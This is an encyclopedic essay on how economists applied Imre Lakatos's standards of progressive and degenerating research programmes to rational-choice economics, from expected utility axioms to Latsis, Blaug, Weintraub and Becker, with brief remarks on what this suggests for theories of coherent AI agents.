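# Lakatosian appraisals of rational-choice economics and what they suggest for AI theories of coherent agents

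## Research programmes, novel facts and expected utility

Lakatosian appraisals of rational-choice economics use the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) to judge whether economics built on rational agents has made scientific progress. Economists and philosophers wrote most of them between 1972 and the early 1990s. Rational-choice economics explains what people and firms do by assuming that each has settled preferences and picks the best available option. When outcomes are uncertain, it usually relies on expected utility theory, in which an agent prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Some theories of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) start from the same assumption, so the economists' experience with it is now also of interest to people who study AI.

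### Lakatos's method

Lakatos began as a follower of Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that scientists should drop the theory once such an observation turns up. The history of astronomy fits this rule badly. If the earth circles the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over the year. Nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, but astronomers had accepted his system long before then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts that Lakatos thought scientists who keep a theory despite contrary observations are often rational, and that he wanted a standard that would not condemn them.

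Newton's laws alone do not imply that a planet will be at a given spot tonight. An astronomer must add assumptions about masses, positions and how telescopes work, and if the forecast fails, she learns only that something among the laws and assumptions is wrong. Partly for this reason, Lakatos judged series of theories, which he called research programmes. The members of a programme agree to keep certain assumptions whatever happens (the hard core) and to change the auxiliary assumptions around them instead (the protective belt). The negative heuristic is the rule against blaming the hard core, and the positive heuristic is a set of hints about what to build next and how to change the belt.

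Lakatos (1968) illustrated the scheme in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. The Newtonian astronomer keeps the laws of motion and gravitation, which are the hard core of her programme. She conjectures that a small unseen planet is pulling the first one off course, calculates its orbit, and builds a bigger telescope to find it. If she sees nothing, she supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite records no cloud, she questions the theory behind its instruments. She never gives up Newton's laws, but each step adds a testable claim, and confirming any of them would count as a triumph for the programme.

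The positive heuristic also sets the order in which researchers tackle problems, largely independently of the latest failed prediction. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed point-like sun, a model his own third law forbade. He then let both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, replaced the points with balls, and only later let the planets attract one another. He knew that the early versions were false. By Lakatos's standards, starting with a model known to be false is no fault, provided its successors make progress. This matters for economics, where critics often complain that models are unrealistic.

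Whether they do depends on three kinds of progress. Lakatos called revisions ad hoc in one of three numbered senses, according to which kind of progress they fail to make. The table follows his colleague Elie Zahar's 1973 definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports them. The examples extend the story of the stray planet.

| Kind of progress | What the revision must do | Label if it fails | Example of failure |
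|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Predict at least one novel fact | Ad hoc₁ | "Newton's laws hold for every body except this planet" |
| Empirical | Predict a novel fact that observers then confirm | Ad hoc₂ | A hidden planet that nobody has looked for yet, or that a search failed to find |
| Heuristic | Follow the programme's own positive heuristic | Ad hoc₃ | A numerical correction to the planet's timetable, with no body or force behind it, that happens to forecast next year's positions |

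For Lakatos, a programme is progressive if its revisions keep adding testable content and some of that content is confirmed now and then. It is degenerating if its revisions only absorb known failures, or if its new predictions keep failing. An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with the programme's predictions. Every programme always has anomalies, so their existence alone doesn't show whether it is progressive or degenerating. In 1968 Lakatos also held that scientists should not eliminate a theory before they have a better one.

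A verdict of degeneration can be overturned. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that the programme explaining group differences in measured intelligence by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of gaps between generations that heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme overtook its hereditarian rival. Lakatos himself came to insist that he only appraised how programmes currently stood and gave no advice about what anyone should work on.

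### What makes a fact novel

At first Lakatos, like Popper, used "novel" in a temporal sense, for facts that nobody knew when the theory appeared. One of his favourite cases was Einstein's prediction that two stars would seem a different distance apart when measured during an eclipse, with the sun nearby, than at night, which no one had thought to check before.

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit nearest the sun, drifts in a way that Newton's mechanics cannot account for. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein completed his general theory of relativity, which implies the correct drift. Because the fact was already known, it is not novel in the temporal sense, and explaining it does not make Einstein's programme more progressive. Zahar thought this absurd and proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem that the theory was built to solve. On his account,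 Einstein had been working on other problems, and the drift emerged as a by-product when Karl Schwarzschild did the calculation. The drift then counts as a novel fact, and this change of definition alone makes Einstein's programme considerably more progressive. Lakatos accepted the amendment in a paper with Zahar, published in 1976 after Lakatos's death.

In 1982 Michael Gardner pointed out a gap in Zahar's wording, which is that a theorist may hope to explain a fact without using it to build the theory. Later writers, above all John Worrall, settled on use as the criterion, so that evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it. Worrall argues that a theorist who adjusts a theory until it yields a known fact has guaranteed the fit in advance. The clearest cases involve free parameters, which are quantities that a general theory leaves open and researchers fill in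 from data. As Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz summarize his view in *Novel Predictions*, real confirmation can come only from data independent of those that fixed the parameters. Worrall denies that it matters at all whether the theory or the evidence came first, and in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he defends this position against a rival account by Patrick Maher.

Colin Howson attacked the idea that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. Suppose someone draws a large number of tickets, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown share of black tickets, and hypothesizes that the true share is close to the share in the sample. The data plainly support this hypothesis, even though they were its only source. Howson is right about the estimate, but the sample supports it only for someone who already accepts the model of random draws, and the fitted number is no evidence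 that this model is correct. Worrall's restriction therefore still holds for disputes over a programme's basic assumptions.

A more awkward objection is that if novelty depends on what a theorist used, a theory's standing depends on what the theorist was thinking, which Jarrett Leplin and others find hard to accept. It may also be impossible to find out, since a person who knows a fact can tailor a theory to it without noticing. Alan Musgrave's alternative avoids the problem by counting a fact as novel if no rival theory explains it, which Barnes calls the theoretical sense of novelty in *The Paradox of Predictivism*. Mercury's orbit passes that test as well. The difficulty with use-novelty is greater in economics than in astronomy, because economists usually know the broad facts about prices, wages and spending before they write down a model.

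### Expected utility theory

Economists have used Lakatos's terms to describe their own field. Hands (1993), in *Popper and Lakatos in Economic Methodology*, cites E. Roy Weintraub's reconstruction of the neo-Walrasian programme, the branch of neoclassical economics that studies how all markets reach equilibrium together. The programme's hard core includes the propositions that agents have preferences over outcomes and that each agent optimizes independently, subject to constraints. Its positive heuristic is to construct theories in which agents optimize, and its protective belt includes almost all of applied microeconomics.

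Expected utility theory gives "optimize" an exact meaning under uncertainty. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern put it on an axiomatic footing in 1944. The objects of choice are lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes; a certain outcome is a lottery with probability 1. Write A ≼ B when the agent finds B at least as good as A. The axioms are these:

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
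- **Transitivity.** If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- **Continuity.** If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields C with probability p and A with probability 1 − p.
- **Independence.** Take any third lottery C and any probability p above zero. Then A ≼ B exactly when the mixture "A with probability p, otherwise C" ≼ the mixture "B with probability p, otherwise C". The part that the two mixtures share makes no difference.

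Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

The utility function u is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, so a·u + b represents the same preferences as u for any a > 0. The theorem is about the pattern of an agent's preferences and does not require the agent to calculate anything. An agent whose preferences have this pattern is coherent in the sense used below.

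An example using holiday destinations from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how preferences can be turned into numerical utilities. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, would be exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If she answers three in four, Bangkok's utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75.

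Now suppose she has a choice between two new gambles. The first is an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, with expected utility 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375. The second is a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam, with expected utility 0.4. If her preferences are coherent, she prefers the second. Since she is indifferent between Bangkok and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, the independence axiom lets her substitute that chance for Bangkok in the first gamble. The first gamble then becomes a 37.5% chance of Cardiff, which is worse than the 40% chance in the second.

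Worrall's point about parameters applies to her answer of three in four. That answer fixes a free parameter, and almost any answer would have been acceptable, so it is no evidence for the theory. Her choice between the two new gambles is a test because it could have gone the other way, but it is a weak one, since a person who tossed a coin would pass it half the time.

Each axiom has its critics, and some of the replies make the theory harder to test. Completeness requires an agent to be able to rank any two options. It is not obvious that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Some economists avoid this objection by defining preference as whatever the agent chooses, but completeness is then true by definition, since she has to choose something. Hands lists completeness among the assumptions that economists could refute in logic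 but not in practice.

Transitivity raises a similar problem. Larry Temkin has argued that a buyer might reasonably compare one pair of cars on speed, the next on safety and the last on looks, and end up with cyclic preferences. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, a full description of the option should include that change, which removes the cycle. This is defensible as a view about rationality, but as a way of handling data it would let a defender remove any observed cycle by redescribing the options afterwards. In Lakatos's terms, a redescription that predicts no further choice is ad hoc₁.

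### A money pump

The most familiar defence of transitivity is that violating it can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and would pay $1 for each swap to an option she prefers. She owns A and has $10.

1. A trader offers B in exchange for A and $1. She accepts, and has B and $9.
2. The trader offers C in exchange for B and $1. She accepts, and has C and $8.
3. The trader offers A in exchange for C and $1. She accepts, and has A and $7.

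She owns what she started with and is $3 poorer, though she preferred to make every trade. Given her preferences, the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call such a series a money pump, and Donald Davidson and colleagues published an early version in 1955. If she merely finds B as good as A and C as good as B, the trader can still profit by charging only for the third exchange.

The agent's cyclic preferences lead to a loss only if she takes each offer on its own, without looking ahead to the third trade, and somebody knows her preferences and can exploit them. This pump also concerns only transitivity, so the other axioms need separate arguments.

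### People do choose so, or they ought to

Expected utility theory can be read as a descriptive or a normative claim. The descriptive claim is that people's actual choices satisfy the axioms, at least closely enough for prediction. The normative claim is that a rational agent's preferences ought to satisfy them, whatever people in fact do. In the gambles that Maurice Allais devised to test the independence axiom, many subjects make a pair of choices that no utility function can represent. This is an anomaly for the descriptive theory but may not be one for the normative theory, since its defender can reply that the subjects made a mistake.

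The money pump is a normative argument. It shows that an agent with cyclical preferences can lose money, but not whether anybody has such preferences. A descriptive conclusion needs a further empirical premise, such as that people notice these losses and correct themselves, or that competition drives out those who do not. In Lakatos's scheme, this premise belongs to the protective belt. An economist who moves from the normative claim to the descriptive one without stating the premise shields the hard core from refutation, because they can count successful predictions as evidence for the theory and dismiss failed ones as lapses from rationality.

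Proponents of coherence-based AI theory expect sufficiently capable AI systems to have coherent preferences, because incoherent preferences waste resources and because training, redesign or self-correction will tend to remove the waste. They therefore predict that these systems will act as expected-utility maximizers, although critics dispute how much the theorems prove about any real agent. Economists kept a very similar assumption in their hard core for decades while they compared its consequences with market data, household surveys and laboratory choices. Human violations of the independence axiom may tell us little about machines, but other lessons depend less on who the agents are. If coherence yielded few predictions about people until economists added assumptions about what those people wanted and believed, then a forecast about AI also needs assumptions about what the AI wants and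 believes.

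## Case histories: Latsis on the firm and Blaug on the neoclassical programme

Economists first applied Lakatos's standards to their own subject by writing case histories. In each one, an economist puts the successive versions of a theory in order, states the assumptions they share and judges whether each revision was progressive. *A Review of Kuhnian and Lakatosian “Explanations” in Economics* (Drakopoulos and Karayiannis, 2005) surveys more than twenty such studies, on subjects ranging from the classical theory of wages to monetarism.

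A case history depends heavily on its author's choices, since nothing in the old journals marks where one programme ends and another begins. In *The Methodology of Economic Research Programmes* (1979), Hands points out that Lakatos accepted this and thought historians always select and interpret events in the light of some view of good science. Hands complained that most of the economists who took up the method overlooked the point and treated the history of their subject as neutral facts. A verdict of progress or degeneration depends on which assumptions are counted as core, and economists drew up quite different lists.

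### A situation with one exit

Spiro Latsis, a student of Lakatos at the London School of Economics, wrote the first of these studies, *Situational determinism in economics* (1972), on the neoclassical theory of the firm. He used "situational determinism" to mean the view that an agent's circumstances determine what it will do. If a cinema is on fire and only one door is open, an observer can predict where the audience will go without knowing anything about their characters. Latsis called this a single-exit situation. In a multiple-exit situation, where several doors are open, the observer needs to know more, such as who noticed which door and who tends to follow a crowd.

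Langlois (1985), in *Rationality, institutions, and explanation*, recounts Latsis's analogy between a car's suspension and a parachutist's legs, which both absorb shocks but have little in common inside. Where the situation leaves only one thing to do, we can call both shock absorbers and ignore how they work. Langlois credits the economist Ludwig von Mises with bringing this kind of modelling into economics, as a way to get definite predictions without denying that people have free will, since the agent may do anything but has only one reasonable course of action.

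Latsis found the purest case in the theory of perfect competition. In Mäki's summary of the argument in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*, the hard core consists of the assumptions that firms maximize profit, have perfect information and make decisions independently. The protective belt includes the assumption that all firms in the industry sell the same product. Resende and Zeidan (2007), in *Lionel Robbins*, also place the number of competitors and the free movement of resources in the belt. The positive heuristic is to find the equilibrium and then work out how it shifts when something changes, a procedure called comparative statics.

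A small example shows how little choice the theory leaves a firm. Take a bakery that can make q crates of bread a day at a cost of q² + 25 dollars. Many other bakeries sell identical bread, and new ones open whenever there is a profit to be made, until the price has fallen to $10 a crate. The bakery's daily profit is then

10q − (q² + 25) = −(q − 5)².

The bakery breaks even if it bakes five crates and loses money if it bakes any other number. If it bakes four, for instance, it takes in $40 and spends $41. An owner who wants to stay in business therefore has to bake five crates, whether they are greedy, lazy or public-spirited.

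### From perfect to monopolistic competition

Real bakeries do not all sell the same bread. In the 1930s Edward Chamberlin developed a theory of monopolistic competition, in which each firm sells a slightly different product and so has some control over its price. Suppose that our bakery's customers like its loaves enough for it to sell q crates at 20 − 3q dollars each. Newcomers have again taken away enough trade to leave no profit for anyone. The bakery's daily profit is now

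(20 − 3q)q − (q² + 25) = −(2q − 5)².

The firm breaks even by selling two and a half crates at $12.50 each, and any other output brings a loss. The owner now appears to choose a price, but there is still only one exit, so Latsis placed both theories in a single research programme. Chamberlin kept the hard core and the heuristic but replaced identical products with differentiated ones in the protective belt.

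By Lakatos's standards, such a revision should predict something new. Latsis concluded that it did not, because the theory yields no novel predictions without data that economists usually lack. In the bakery example, suppose the town grows and more bakeries open. Under perfect competition, if costs stay the same, the price returns to $10 and each bakery again makes five crates. Under monopolistic competition, the result depends on how the newcomers change the slope of this bakery's demand curve. If customers come to see the different breads as close substitutes, the slope might fall from 3 to about 0.56, and the bakery would then sell four crates at $10.25. If the newcomers take its less loyal customers, the slope might rise to 5.25, and it would sell two crates at $14.50. The theory allows both outcomes and can't predict which will occur until someone measures the slope. Latsis judged that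 the programme had failed to make even theoretical progress and was degenerating.

His verdict is a little harsh, because Chamberlin's theory has one implication that perfect competition lacks. It implies that firms produce less than the amount at which their average cost is lowest. The bakery makes two and a half crates when five would be cheapest per crate. But to test this, an economist would have to know a firm's costs at outputs it has never produced.

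Fritz Machlup, an economist who had long defended the orthodox theory of the firm, replied in 1974. According to Resende and Zeidan, he accused Latsis of confusing actions with reactions, reactions with their effects, and the effects of what particular people do with the effects of what imaginary, typical firms do collectively. The last complaint is the most important. Machlup thought that the theory describes how an industry responds to an event such as a new tax, and was never meant to portray any actual manager. If he is right, it hardly matters that actual managers have more freedom than the theory gives them. But his reply does not supply the missing predictions, because the price and output of the whole trade remain unsettled in the bakery example.

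Latsis stopped short of saying that economists should abandon the programme. According to Mäki, he granted that it was useful for developing mathematical techniques and that it could answer some questions that its rival, economic behaviouralism, could not. Latsis favoured behaviouralism, which studies how people and organizations actually reach decisions, but it was still young in 1972, which gave him another reason not to pass a final judgement. Mäki also points out that Latsis compared two programmes but measured the progress of only one, and that most of those who followed him did not compare programmes at all.

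### Simon, Coats and the inside of the agent

In September 1974, seven months after Lakatos died, Latsis brought philosophers and economists together in Nafplion, Greece, for nearly two weeks to discuss research programmes in physics and economics. *Method and appraisal in economics* (Latsis 1976) collected the papers from the economics sessions. The book did much to set the agenda for philosophers of economics until 1989, when most of them turned against Lakatos's method at a conference on Capri.

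Several of the chapters were case histories. Neil de Marchi wrote about the Leontief paradox, an anomaly in the theory of international trade. The theory implies that a country rich in capital will export goods that take a lot of capital to make, but in 1953 Wassily Leontief found that American exports used less capital, relative to labour, than the goods that competed with imports. De Marchi saw clear signs of a Lakatosian research programme in the work of trade theorists.

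Herbert Simon, whose work had inspired Latsis's preference for behaviouralism, contributed a chapter titled "From substantive to procedural rationality". An agent is substantively rational if it picks the best action for its goals. It is procedurally rational if its way of choosing works well, given its limited knowledge and computing ability. Simon held that people facing complicated problems "satisfice", meaning they settle for an option that is good enough.

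Latsis borrowed an illustration from an earlier paper of Simon's, which Langlois quotes at length. Someone pours molasses into a bowl of irregular shape. If the bowl stays still, we can predict where the molasses will end up from the shape of the bowl and the fact that gravity pulls a liquid's centre of mass as low as it will go. But to predict how the molasses moves on the way, we have to learn a good deal about molasses. Simon thought that agents' goals and surroundings may likewise be enough to predict where they finally settle, but that to predict their behaviour in the short run, or in a complex and fast-changing environment, we need to know how they work inside. Like the prediction for the motionless bowl, coherence-based AI theory leaves out internal workings, forecasting what an advanced system will do from its goals and surroundings.

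Langlois doubts that economists need as much psychology as Simon thought. If people settle for a good-enough option only because further calculation takes time and effort, then stopping early is optimal once we count that time and effort, and satisficing is just a form of maximizing. He also agrees with Friedrich Hayek that economists mainly want to explain the unintended results of many people's actions. Customs and institutions narrow what each person has to think about, so economists can often do without a detailed psychology.

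Langlois's objection to maximizing goes deeper than Simon's. An agent can only find the best option from a given list of options, judged by given goals. If it chose the list by maximizing too, it would need another list to choose from, and so on without end, so at some point the list must come from elsewhere. In his view, a single-exit model has one exit because the economist decided beforehand which options the agent would consider. In the bakery example, the owner could only choose how much bread to bake. An owner who thought of selling coffee, or of buying the bakery next door, would have found another exit.

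A. W. Coats's chapter on economics and psychology in the volume, subtitled "The death and resurrection of a research programme", reconstructs two opposed schools in Lakatos's terms: the theory that explains value by marginal utility, and institutionalism, whose members wanted economics to pay more attention to habits and social institutions. *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics* (Ostapiuk 2026) describes how orthodox economists parted from psychology. The first marginal utility theorists thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction but never found a convincing way to measure it. From about 1900, economists began to assume only that people can rank their options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to drop mental rankings too and base the theory on consistent choices that anyone can observe. Economists therefore turned to situational determinism, and stopped asking what goes on inside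 the agent, partly because they had tried to measure it and failed.

### Blaug and innocuous falsificationism

Mark Blaug, a historian of economics, did more than anyone to spread Lakatos's ideas among economists. His chapter in the 1976 volume, first published the year before, compared Lakatos with Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists work for long periods within a shared paradigm until a crisis leads to a revolution. Economists had taken up Kuhn's vocabulary in the 1960s. Coats, for example, concluded in 1969 that economics had seen only one paradigm, the theory of equilibrium through markets, and only one revolution, Keynes's.

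Blaug found Kuhn's word "paradigm" so vague that he wanted economists to stop using it unless they put it in inverted commas. Kuhn's account also fitted the history of economics poorly. Blaug saw the supposed marginal revolution of the 1870s as a gradual transformation, and rival schools of economics have often coexisted for decades. Lakatos's scheme allows for several competing programmes and offers a standard for comparing them, whereas Kuhn mostly described how scientists behave. Blaug's main example was Keynes's programme, which he judged progressive because it had predicted novel facts. Drakopoulos and Karayiannis report Hands's reply that Keynes had already used many of those facts when he built the theory. By the standard of use-novelty, those facts would not count as novel.

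In *The Methodology of Economics* (1980; second edition 1992), Blaug examined the neoclassical programme as a whole. He called its members' working philosophy "innocuous falsificationism". Economists say that a theory must face tests it could fail, but they seldom carry them out. They are usually content to show that the facts agree with their theory, and Blaug compared much of this work to "playing tennis with the net down". Hausman (2023), in *Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos*, agrees that few economists practise the falsificationism that many preach, although he also criticizes Popper's and Lakatos's standards.

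The theory of consumer choice was one of Blaug's examples. Over several decades economists had rebuilt it with fewer and weaker assumptions, going from measurable utility to rankings and then to observed choices. He thought that all this effort had added very little to what they could predict about demand. An equation named after Eugen Slutsky shows the difficulty. If x is the amount of a good that someone buys, p its price and m her income, then

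∂x/∂p = S − x · (∂x/∂m).

S is the substitution effect, the change in her purchases when the price rises and someone gives her just enough money to make up for it. If her preferences are coherent, S cannot be positive. The other term appears because a higher price also makes her poorer, which can raise or lower her purchases. A poor family that lives mainly on bread may have to give up meat when the price of bread rises, and then buy more bread. The theory therefore allows demand to rise or fall when the price goes up, and economists had believed in falling demand curves long before anyone wrote down the axioms.

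In 1962 Gary Becker showed that the law of demand, by which people buy less of a good when its price rises, can hold even if buyers are not rational. If shoppers each spend $12 on bread and cheese in random proportions, and both are $1 apiece, they buy six of each on average. If the price of bread then doubles, they can afford at most six loaves, and their average falls to three. Their limited income causes the drop, although none of them has coherent preferences. A fall in total sales after a price rise is therefore very weak evidence that the buyers' preferences are coherent.

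Langlois discusses a reply by Israel Kirzner, who asked where the new price had come from. Becker's shoppers can behave at random because the sellers deliberately adjust their prices to conditions. If everyone behaved at random, prices would have no tendency to move towards equilibrium, at least in the short run. Over a longer period, bankruptcy might remove the firms whose prices were too high, but if prices are really random, the expensive firms will not reliably fail first. Langlois concludes that the theory needs somebody to adapt reasonably, which is a much weaker requirement than that everyone maximize utility.

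Blaug's other test case was the theory of human capital, which treats education as an investment. He stated its hard core as the idea that people spend money on themselves for future benefits as well as present enjoyment. Suppose a year at college costs $20,000 in fees and lost wages and raises a person's pay by $2,000 a year. If we ignore interest, a student with forty working years ahead gets back $80,000, whereas someone ten years from retirement recovers only the cost. This leads to the testable predictions that students should be mostly young and that enrolment should respond to fees and to graduates' pay.

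Blaug thought that the human capital programme had begun well and then started to degenerate. In 1976, in a survey he called slightly jaundiced, he complained that its members kept adding special assumptions to explain awkward results and repeating the same calculations with new data. He expected it to give way to theories of screening, in which employers pay graduates more because a degree helps identify able people, whether or not college has taught them anything useful. Both theories imply that graduates earn more, so their higher pay does not help to decide between the two. Blaug's appraisal is more useful than many others because he names a rival and identifies what was going wrong in the research. However, his forecast has not come true, and economists still use human capital theory.

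### Rival lists of core assumptions

Latsis, Coats, Blaug and E. Roy Weintraub all claimed to have found a hard core in orthodox economics. Weintraub's list of core assumptions for general equilibrium theory was mentioned earlier.

| Author | Programme | Proposed hard core |
|---|---|---|
| Latsis (1972) | Theory of the firm | Profit maximization; independent decisions; complete relevant knowledge |
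| Coats (1976) | Marginal utility explanation of value | Eight propositions, with five rules of positive heuristic |
| Blaug (1976) | Competitive theory before Keynes | Weak versions of rational calculation, constant tastes, independent decisions, perfect knowledge and certainty, and free movement of resources |
| Blaug (1976, 1980) | Human capital | People spend on themselves for future benefits as well as present enjoyment |
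| Weintraub (1985) | General equilibrium | Agents exist; they have preferences over outcomes; they optimize independently under constraints; they choose in interrelated markets; they have full relevant knowledge; outcomes are coordinated, so economists must discuss them with reference to equilibrium |

Some of the differences are harmless, because the authors were describing programmes of different sizes. Others matter, because an appraiser could call the programme progressive or degenerating on the same evidence, depending on where she drew its boundary. In 1970 George Akerlof published a model of the market for used cars in which sellers know more than buyers. Latsis and Weintraub both put complete knowledge in the core, so by their lists Akerlof had left the neoclassical programme, and any later success of his idea belongs to a rival. Resende and Zeidan put only rational decision-making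 under scarcity in the core, so by their list models with unequal information are among the programme's own achievements.

Blaug's "weak versions" cause a different problem. He weakened the assumptions because the strong versions are obviously false of real people. But if the core contains only the assumptions that people calculate to some extent and know something about their situation, it rules out very little, and nearly all the predictions must come from the protective belt.

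Hausman's objection to Weintraub is the most important for the study of coherent agents. Drakopoulos and Karayiannis report his argument that completeness and transitivity cannot belong to the programme's hard core, because some explanations within the programme involve agents whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive. Weintraub claimed that the programme was empirically progressive. If Hausman is right, its successes would not show that its agents are coherent, because some of its explanations do not assume coherence.

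The same difficulty arises with the rival programmes. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, defined a programme of evolutionary economics with its own hard core. Drakopoulos and Karayiannis count five propositions in that core, while Resende and Zeidan count four. Mäki thinks critics have made too much of such difficulties. He argues that every science has more and less stable parts, and that a philosopher may treat the stable ones as fixed for a time, just as economists hold a firm's equipment constant in the short run. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it does not help a reader decide whether Akerlof's model belongs inside or outside.

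### Latsis's verdict after 1972

Economists returned to monopolistic competition, Latsis's example of a barren revision, after Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published a version in 1977 that was easy to build into other models. They combined it with increasing returns, where a firm's average cost falls as it produces more. Mäki lists international trade, urban and regional economics, growth and development among the fields that benefited, and suggests that a more generous appraisal might now be justified. In *Monopolistic Competition Without Apology*, Thisse and Ushchev survey what economists have achieved with monopolistic competition and argue that it is a market structure in its own right.

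How far this overturns Latsis's verdict depends on novelty. The new trade theorists explained why similar countries sell each other similar goods, such as French and German cars, but they built their models partly to account for this known fact, so it is not use-novel. A better candidate is the implication of Paul Krugman's 1980 model that a country with unusually strong home demand for a product will tend to export it. Donald Davis and David Weinstein later looked for this effect in Japanese regional data and found it in some industries but not in others. Because the firms in these models still maximize profit, the credit goes to the programme that Latsis had called degenerating. Mäki cautions that the meaning of "monopolistic competition" changed along the way. Even so, Latsis's 1972 judgement, based on one revision, turned out to be a poor guide to what the programme could still produce.

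The single-exit description has also become less accurate. Resende and Zeidan point out that game theory brought multiple exits into orthodox economics. If two firms will both profit from using the same type of plug, and two types are equally good, each firm has reason to choose whatever the other chooses. There are then two equilibria, and profit maximization does not determine which one the firms reach. Resende and Zeidan also argue that any model with probabilities in it removes the single exit. Expected utility theory still picks out a best action (or several equally good ones), but to find it we need to know the agent's beliefs and utilities as well as the situation. Two people offered the same gamble may choose differently because one dislikes risk more.

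Later writers disagreed about whether the behaviouralist rival had fulfilled Latsis's hopes. Nightingale concluded in 1994 that it had not developed as Latsis expected, and that Latsis had argued for it on grounds that did not fit Lakatos's method. Nightingale favoured his own evolutionary programme, which drops the single representative agent and lets competition select among firms that differ. In his view, this programme had absorbed most of the behaviouralist one and was theoretically progressive. In 2006 Mäki thought that Latsis's vision had been "just right", because behavioural economics had become a large field with its own name. The two disagree partly because they wrote twelve years apart, and partly over whether a theory of how firms evolve belongs to the same programme as laboratory work on individual choice. Mäki also says that economists moved towards behavioural economics independently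 of Latsis's Lakatosian arguments.

### The charge against Becker

Ostapiuk's appraisal of Becker is the most recent of these. In 1976 Becker described the heart of his approach as maximizing behaviour, market equilibrium and stable preferences, "used relentlessly and unflinchingly". Ostapiuk puts utility maximization, instrumental rationality (pursuing one's goals consistently, whatever they are) and equilibrium in the core, but treats stable preferences as a negative heuristic. He admits that others may define the core differently.

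Ostapiuk then describes the replies that protect each part of this core. Giving a kidney to a stranger looks like a failure to maximize utility, but an economist can say that giving brings the donor utility. Students who choose a degree that leads to badly paid work may value other things than money, or may have done the best they could with poor information. If too many of them train for the same profession, the labour market is only temporarily out of equilibrium, and falling wages will correct it. If a smoker says she wants to quit but keeps smoking, her actions show that she prefers to smoke. Ostapiuk concludes that no observation could count against the core, that Becker's approach is a tautology and that it is therefore a degenerating programme. He extends the verdict to neoclassical economics as a whole.

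Ostapiuk's account of these defences is convincing, but it does not show that Becker's programme is degenerating, since the members of every programme shield their hard core, as Newton's followers did. To show that, Ostapiuk would have to check the predictions of the particular models Becker and his followers built, which are often more specific than the claim that people maximize something.

Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction, published in 1988, is a good test. It describes addicts as people with stable preferences who look ahead and weigh present pleasure against future harm. Ostapiuk finds this grotesque, and it may well be as a description of a relapsing alcoholic. But the model implies that smokers who learn of a tax increase due next year will start to smoke less this year. That prediction was risky enough to satisfy Lakatos, because a theory of short-sighted addicts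 would not lead anyone to expect it. In 1994 Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy reported evidence of such foresight in American cigarette sales. Ten years later Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same kind of test to other goods and found that milk appeared to be addictive too. The method that seemed to confirm the prediction would therefore also have found rational addiction where there was none.

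## The search for novel facts in market and household data

The evidence that smokers look ahead became much weaker once the same method also implied that milk was addictive. An economist who credits an optimizing theory with a novel fact has to show both that nobody used the fact to build the theory and that people who do not optimize would have behaved differently. In the 1980s economists and philosophers argued mainly about which facts were novel. Studies of household purchases let them compare optimizers with people who choose at random.

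### The claim of empirical progress

Weintraub (1988), in *The neo-Walrasian program is empirically progressive*, defended the programme whose hard core he had set out earlier. He treated Kenneth Arrow, Gerard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie's model of general equilibrium as an instance of that core. He thought economists who proved that such a model has an equilibrium were hardening the core, so he looked for progress in the applied work of the protective belt. Weiss (2002), in *The Best Way to do Economics*, lists Weintraub's rules for that work. Under these rules, economists should build theories in which agents optimize and which predict how an equilibrium will change. They should avoid theories in which irrational behaviour plays any role or equilibrium has no meaning, and they should not test the hard core.

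A programme that covers almost all of applied microeconomics is bound to make some successful predictions, but it is harder to show that its core contributed to them. Weintraub reports the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg's objection that the reconstruction may well capture the programme's core, but that the real issues concern the role of the theories in the belt. An economist who predicts that a petrol tax will reduce driving gets no help from a proof that equilibrium exists. She may not even need to assume that drivers optimize, since Becker's shoppers, who choose at random, would also buy less petrol.

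Rosenberg (1986), in *Lakatosian Consolations for Economics*, also suspected that Lakatos had become popular because he offered economists a better defence against their critics. They had long relied on Milton Friedman's view that a theory should be judged by whether its consequences are confirmed, however unrealistic its assumptions. Weintraub (1987), in *Rosenberg's “Lakatosian Consolations for Economists”*, summarized the charge that Lakatos's method seems to let some work count as scientific even though nobody has tested it or could. This complaint is fair for existence proofs but carries less weight against applied work, where Weintraub could answer it by producing the predictions.

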